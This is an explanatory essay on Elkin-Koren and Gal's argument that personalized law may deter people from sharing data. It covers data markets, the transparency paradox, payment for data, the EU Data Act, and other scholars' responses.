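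In this model, a chilling effect can be good or bad. With ρ at 0.9, the platform stops buying data when v rises above about 2.8. If the prospect of government access raised v from 2 to 3, it would end a harmful trade, but if it raised v from 0.5 to 3, it would end a beneficial one. If it raised v only from 2 to 2.5, people would keep selling and lose more than before. The model omits any benefit from the government's own use of the data.

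In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a data market works efficiently if the people who value privacy highly have nothing in common with other users, but closing the market can raise welfare when those people closely resemble others who sell their data cheaply. The model also suggests a limit to the chilling effect. If the state can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, buying a car without sensors protects the driver's privacy less, so fewer people may do so.

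Ben-Shahar's case for personalized law depends on plentiful data, but his *Data Pollution* (2018) compares the harm that data can do to others with industrial pollution. The fitness app Strava, for example, published a map of its users' workouts that revealed the locations of secret US military sites. No single user's record would have done so. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that the benefits of data-driven personalization may far exceed the harm from data-driven discrimination, and that limits on data collection would reduce benefits as well as harms and hold back innovation. But he argues that benefits and harms need different treatment, because firms can often profit from the benefits, while nobody has to pay for the harms.

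Elkin-Koren and Gal's concern about benefits to others is weaker when a manufacturer can profit from those benefits. If better brakes sell more cars, the manufacturer has a reason to collect braking data and can offer drivers a discount for providing them. But the discount might have to be very large to persuade a driver who expects to face a stricter legal duty, and the manufacturer cannot charge for every benefit, such as the safety of pedestrians.

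The same disclosure can also help some people and harm others. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that reveals information about one customer to a second seller, which then changes the prices it offers to similar customers. Those who would have been offered a low price may face a higher one, while some who would have faced a high price get a discount. In the model, letting customers decide whether a seller may use another person's record to set their price works better than banning disclosure or leaving it unregulated.

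Whether less collection would raise welfare therefore depends on which records disappear. A tax or a legal limit could target the data that do most harm to others, such as maps of secret bases. Under a chilling effect, people instead withdraw the data that might hurt them personally. In the example of the 1,000 drivers, the missing records belong to the people most likely to crash, whose records a manufacturer would most need to make its cars safer.

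## What policy lessons do the authors draw, and how have scholars responded?

Elkin-Koren and Gal recommend that governments weigh the gain from better enforcement against the innovation they may lose before adopting personalized law. Their example of an innovation at risk is personalized medicine, which, like a personal speed limit, needs detailed records about individuals. They do not ask governments to reject personalized law, because a chilling effect can remove harmful data as well as useful data, so preventing it is not always worthwhile.

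This comparison is harder than an ordinary cost-benefit estimate because the law may change the data its benefits depend on. Suppose, using invented figures, that personal speed limits cost $40 million a year to run and would prevent $100 million of harm if drivers kept supplying data as they do now, for an apparent net gain of $60 million. If some drivers avoid sensors, the limits might prevent only $80 million of harm, and slower progress in car safety might cost another $30 million. The net gain would then be $10 million, and if the loss from slower progress exceeded $40 million, the uniform limit would be better.

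Elkin-Koren and Gal offer no way to estimate the real figures. Lost innovation would probably be the hardest to measure, since nobody can count the products that firms never developed. Their advice that a government should ask the question early is easier to follow. They reason that a government that has already given some citizens personal limits may find it hard to stop.

Porat, a leading advocate of personalized law, also recommends caution. In the University of Chicago Law School's article, he says governments should introduce personalized law gradually, starting where data about differences between people are especially reliable and relevant. But data that meet this condition today could become less reliable once people know how the law uses them. A gradual introduction would still help to answer Elkin-Koren and Gal's question, because if one region adopted personal speed limits, researchers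 could check whether sales of cars with sensors fell there and not elsewhere.

### Tools for protecting the supply of data

In one paragraph of their conclusion, Elkin-Koren and Gal list several ways to reduce the chilling effect, and they leave a full analysis to others. One is to make firms share the data they have collected. They consider this inefficient because firms might then collect less and worse data.

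A government could also compel collection, for example by requiring a sensor in every new car. Manufacturers could no longer attract worried customers by leaving the sensor out. But Elkin-Koren and Gal warn that compulsion might make people more reluctant to share their data. Some drivers might keep an older car or have their trips recorded under someone else's name. They add in a footnote that common data standards, which governance-by-data may need, can also discourage some innovation, because they can cost small firms more than large ones.

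A government could instead promise to limit how it uses the data, now and in the future. Elkin-Koren and Gal think this requires a high level of trust in the government. The promise would therefore do the least to reassure people who are most worried about sharing. Even writing it into law may not reassure them, because a later legislature can change the law.

The essay mentions three more tools: giving people control over sharing, setting default rules that encourage them to provide data, and penalizing fake data. Elkin-Koren and Gal say only that each has limitations and drawbacks, but their wider argument suggests some possibilities. If people can opt out through something like a Do Not Track list, those with the most to fear from a stricter rule may be the first to leave. A default that shares data unless the driver objects would keep more people in, but some might opt out after receiving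 a lower speed limit.

Penalties for faking data work only if the government can detect it. In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, an article on how people respond to personalized law, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) argue that detecting such behaviour is generally costly, difficult and imperfect. Harsher penalties can compensate for rare detection, but politics limits how harsh they can be. Elkin-Koren and Gal point out that some people may have a reason not to falsify data. A driver with a good record, for example, may prefer to keep it accurate if the government would otherwise judge them from a less accurate source.

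### The transparency paradox

Elkin-Koren and Gal also consider openness about how firms and governments share data a limited solution, because it addresses only the fear that officials will misuse the data. It does not help a driver who trusts officials but expects an accurate analysis to lead to a stricter limit.

The transparency paradox also means that openness can reduce the incentive to collect data. Suppose a manufacturer spends money to discover that drivers who brake late at dusk have more crashes. If the state has to publish this finding to justify its speed limits, competitors can use it for free, and the manufacturer has less reason to look for similar findings.

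How large this loss is depends on how much the state reveals. The state reveals less by saying that the formula considers late braking than by publishing the exact weight it gets, and much less than by publishing the records. An independent inspector could also check the system confidentially, although the public would then have to trust the inspector. The paradox is therefore a reason to limit what the state publishes, but it does not rule out checking the system.

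Another drawback of openness, according to Barry and colleagues, is that an algorithm becomes easier to manipulate the more a regulator reveals about it. This matters more for some factors than for others. Drivers who learn that late braking counts may brake earlier, which makes the roads safer, but if they learn that exclamation marks count, they may stop using them without driving any more safely.

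Courts have faced a similar conflict between commercial secrecy and public scrutiny. Barry and colleagues discuss the case of Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2013, partly because a commercial program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community. Loomis saw the score but not how the program had calculated it. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, but said that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The company's secret was its formula, whereas Elkin-Koren and Gal are concerned about the data firms collect.

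In another of Barry and colleagues' examples, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much care to give people with disabilities, and some of those who lost care sued. Their lawyer asked the president of the organization that had designed the algorithm to apply it to one plaintiff, and the president realized that the state had used the wrong calculation. The state agreed to restore that person's care. Openness may therefore also reduce the fear of mistakes, which Elkin-Koren and Gal give as one reason people withhold data. But it took a federal lawsuit to find this mistake, so publishing a formula might not be enough.

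### Would paying people cancel deterrence?

Elkin-Koren and Gal argue in a footnote that paying people for their data would cancel deterrence. Whether this argument holds depends on how the government sets the payment.

Suppose that obeying a personal speed limit costs a reckless driver $300 a year in lost time, while ignoring it costs $500 in expected fines. The driver can also refuse to share data and keep the ordinary limit at no cost. The table uses these invented figures to compare three policies.

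| Payment for the data | Result if the driver obeys | Result if the driver speeds | Advantage of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$300 | −$500 | $200 |
| Fixed $300 | $0 | −$200 | $200 |
| Whatever the rule costs the driver, including fines | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The driver refuses to share without payment. If the driver receives a fixed payment of $300, sharing causes no loss, and obeying the limit still leaves the driver $200 better off than breaking it. More generally, if P is the payment, T the cost of the lost time and F the expected fine, the driver gets P − T by obeying and P − F by speeding. P is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice, and the driver obeys whenever T < F. The payment removes the fine's deterrent effect only if it rises with the fines, as in the last row.

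However, a payment could weaken another deterrent, because drivers who know that a bad record leads to a strict limit have a reason to drive carefully. If the government paid $300 only to those with strict limits, a bad record would cost them nothing, and Elkin-Koren and Gal's objection would hold. If it paid everyone who shared data, careful drivers would keep the $300 while reckless drivers only broke even, so a good record would still be worth $300.

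A fixed payment to everyone therefore preserves both reasons to drive carefully, but it could be expensive. If the government paid 1,000 drivers $300 each, and 900 would have shared their data for nothing, it would spend $300,000 to get the records of the other 100, or $3,000 per record. It would still not get data from drivers for whom the strict limit cost more than $300. The footnote is right that payment is a poor solution in many cases, but the reason is often its cost rather than its effect on deterrence.

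### The EU Data Act as a comparison

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, is an example of compulsory sharing. Its Chapter V requires companies to give a public body data they already hold when the body shows an "exceptional need" for the data to carry out its legal duties in the public interest.

An exceptional need can arise in a public emergency, such as a natural disaster, when a public body cannot get the data in time by other means. It can also arise outside an emergency, but then the body can request only non-personal data, and only for a specific public task set out in law, such as producing official statistics. It must also first have tried every other way of getting the data, including offering to buy them at the market price. Small firms are exempt from these non-emergency requests.

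Public bodies also cannot use Chapter V to prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal or administrative offences, or for customs or tax administration, so the police could not use it to collect a reckless driver's speeding records. A transport ministry could not use it to build a file on each driver either, because outside an emergency it can request only non-personal data. It might be able to request totals for each road if a law gave it a specific task that required them, but these could support only a uniform speed limit.

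The rules on compensation fit the essay's analysis of price more closely. Larger firms must supply data for free in an emergency. For other requests, a firm can usually charge the technical and organizational cost of supplying the data, plus a reasonable margin. This limit prevents a firm with unique data from demanding a monopoly price, but it does not compensate the firm for collecting the data or for losing customers who dislike the sharing.

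The Act also contains the kind of promise about future use that Elkin-Koren and Gal describe. A public body may not use the data in ways incompatible with its request, and must erase them when it no longer needs them. *Private sector trust in data sharing enablers in the European Union* connects the Act with the concern that a lack of legal clarity will make businesses fear others using their data against them. Clear limits may reduce that fear, but they do not give drivers a general guarantee, because the Act leaves in place other European and national laws that let the police obtain data from companies.

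These limits may become tighter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would restrict the duty in Chapter V to public emergencies. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The 2023 rules were therefore still in force then.

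The Act compels firms to share data, as in the essay, but for different purposes. If European firms keep collecting as much data as before, that will be little evidence of how personalized law would affect data collection, because the Act does not let governments use the data to set or enforce a duty for each person. The Act does show that a legislature can require sharing for some public purposes while excluding those most likely to frighten data subjects.

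### How other scholars have used the essay

Barry and colleagues cite the essay twice, both times in footnotes. In one, they support the point that privacy concerns may lead society to restrict what regulators can see by quoting Elkin-Koren and Gal's remark that sharing data for law enforcement raises "obvious concerns for civil liberties". Elkin-Koren and Gal make this remark to introduce a problem that others had already studied. The other footnote gives Elkin-Koren and Gal's main point, that using data for regulation can change the incentive to collect data and so reduce the amount available. But it accompanies a sentence about legal restrictions on personal information, and Barry and colleagues neither develop nor dispute the point.

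Barry and colleagues make a partly similar argument. They expect people to withhold information, give false information and imitate those whom the law treats better. They cite examples from commerce, where customers have tried to appear more price-sensitive than they were. Some Amazon shoppers looked at products without buying them, and some Uber riders requested rides and cancelled when they saw the fare.

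They also examine moral hazard, which can arise even when the data are complete and accurate. In moral hazard, a rule encourages people to put themselves in a worse position because the law then treats them better. In one of Barry and colleagues' examples, a company can build either of two factories. One costs $1 million to build and another $300,000 to clean up. The other costs $1.1 million to build and another $900,000 to clean up. Reducing the pollution from either factory is worth $500,000 to society.

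A personalized rule that requires a clean-up only when the benefit exceeds the cost would apply to the first factory but not the second. The company would pay $1.3 million for the first and $1.1 million for the second, so it would build the second, which is harder to clean. A uniform rule requiring every factory to clean up would raise the cost of the second to $2 million, so the company would build the first. Net of the benefit of less pollution, the first factory costs society $800,000 and the second $1.1 million. The personalized rule therefore leaves society $300,000 worse off, even though the regulator knows every cost.

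Barry and colleagues mainly ask whether the law produces the right result for those it regulates. Elkin-Koren and Gal are also concerned with people the law doesn't regulate, such as a pedestrian who would have benefited from better brakes. Personalized law could produce the wrong result for those it regulates without harming data markets, as in the example of the factories. It could also make a reckless driver slow down but lead other drivers to avoid cars that learn from their data.

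In a footnote, Barry and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first article on personalized law to address these issues in depth. They discuss earlier work by Porat and Strahilevitz there, but not Elkin-Koren and Gal, who had already written about withheld data, false data and attempts to obtain a better personal rule. The claim is fair for moral hazard and for the detailed analysis of how regulators might respond, but less convincing for the withholding of data, which is central to Elkin-Koren and Gal's 2019 essay.

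Barry and colleagues add that regulators may choose to personalize less than they could, which is a reason to expect a smaller chilling effect. They compare this with Target, which identified pregnant customers from their purchases and found that very specific coupons made them uncomfortable. Target then began mixing in unrelated offers, such as lawn mowers beside diapers, to make the selection look random. A regulator might likewise avoid a rule that reveals how much it knows. But a regulator that hid its knowledge while still using the data would give up the openness that Elkin-Koren and Gal assume in their answer to the problem of secret access.

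Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss attempts to manipulate the law in their 2021 book, *Personalized Law*. In the University of Chicago Law School's article about the book, Ben-Shahar says that more data can make an algorithm harder to game, as Elkin-Koren and Gal also say. The article does not mention their essay, and this point answers only part of their argument. A driver may struggle to falsify 50 measurements at once, but can avoid all 50 by choosing a car without sensors. Collecting more kinds of data might even give the driver more reason to do so.

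In *The economics of Business-to-Government data sharing*, the economists Martens and Duch-Brown (2020) address the related problem of why companies share so little data with governments. One explanation they give is that a company may suspect the government will use the data to enforce market regulations or competition rules against it. Here the firm fears enforcement against itself, whereas a car manufacturer in Elkin-Koren and Gal's main example worries about losing customers who fear enforcement against them.

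The two works lead to different views of compulsion. Martens and Duch-Brown treat compulsory sharing with fair compensation as one possible solution, alongside voluntary payments and trusted intermediaries. Compulsion could also ease another obstacle they identify, a firm's fear of falling behind competitors that do not share. If every manufacturer has to share, none loses customers to a rival that keeps its records private. But customers could still keep an older car or supply false data. Martens and Duch-Brown also argue that a high price for data may be justified because it encourages firms to collect more. Compensation limited to the cost of sharing would reduce that benefit.
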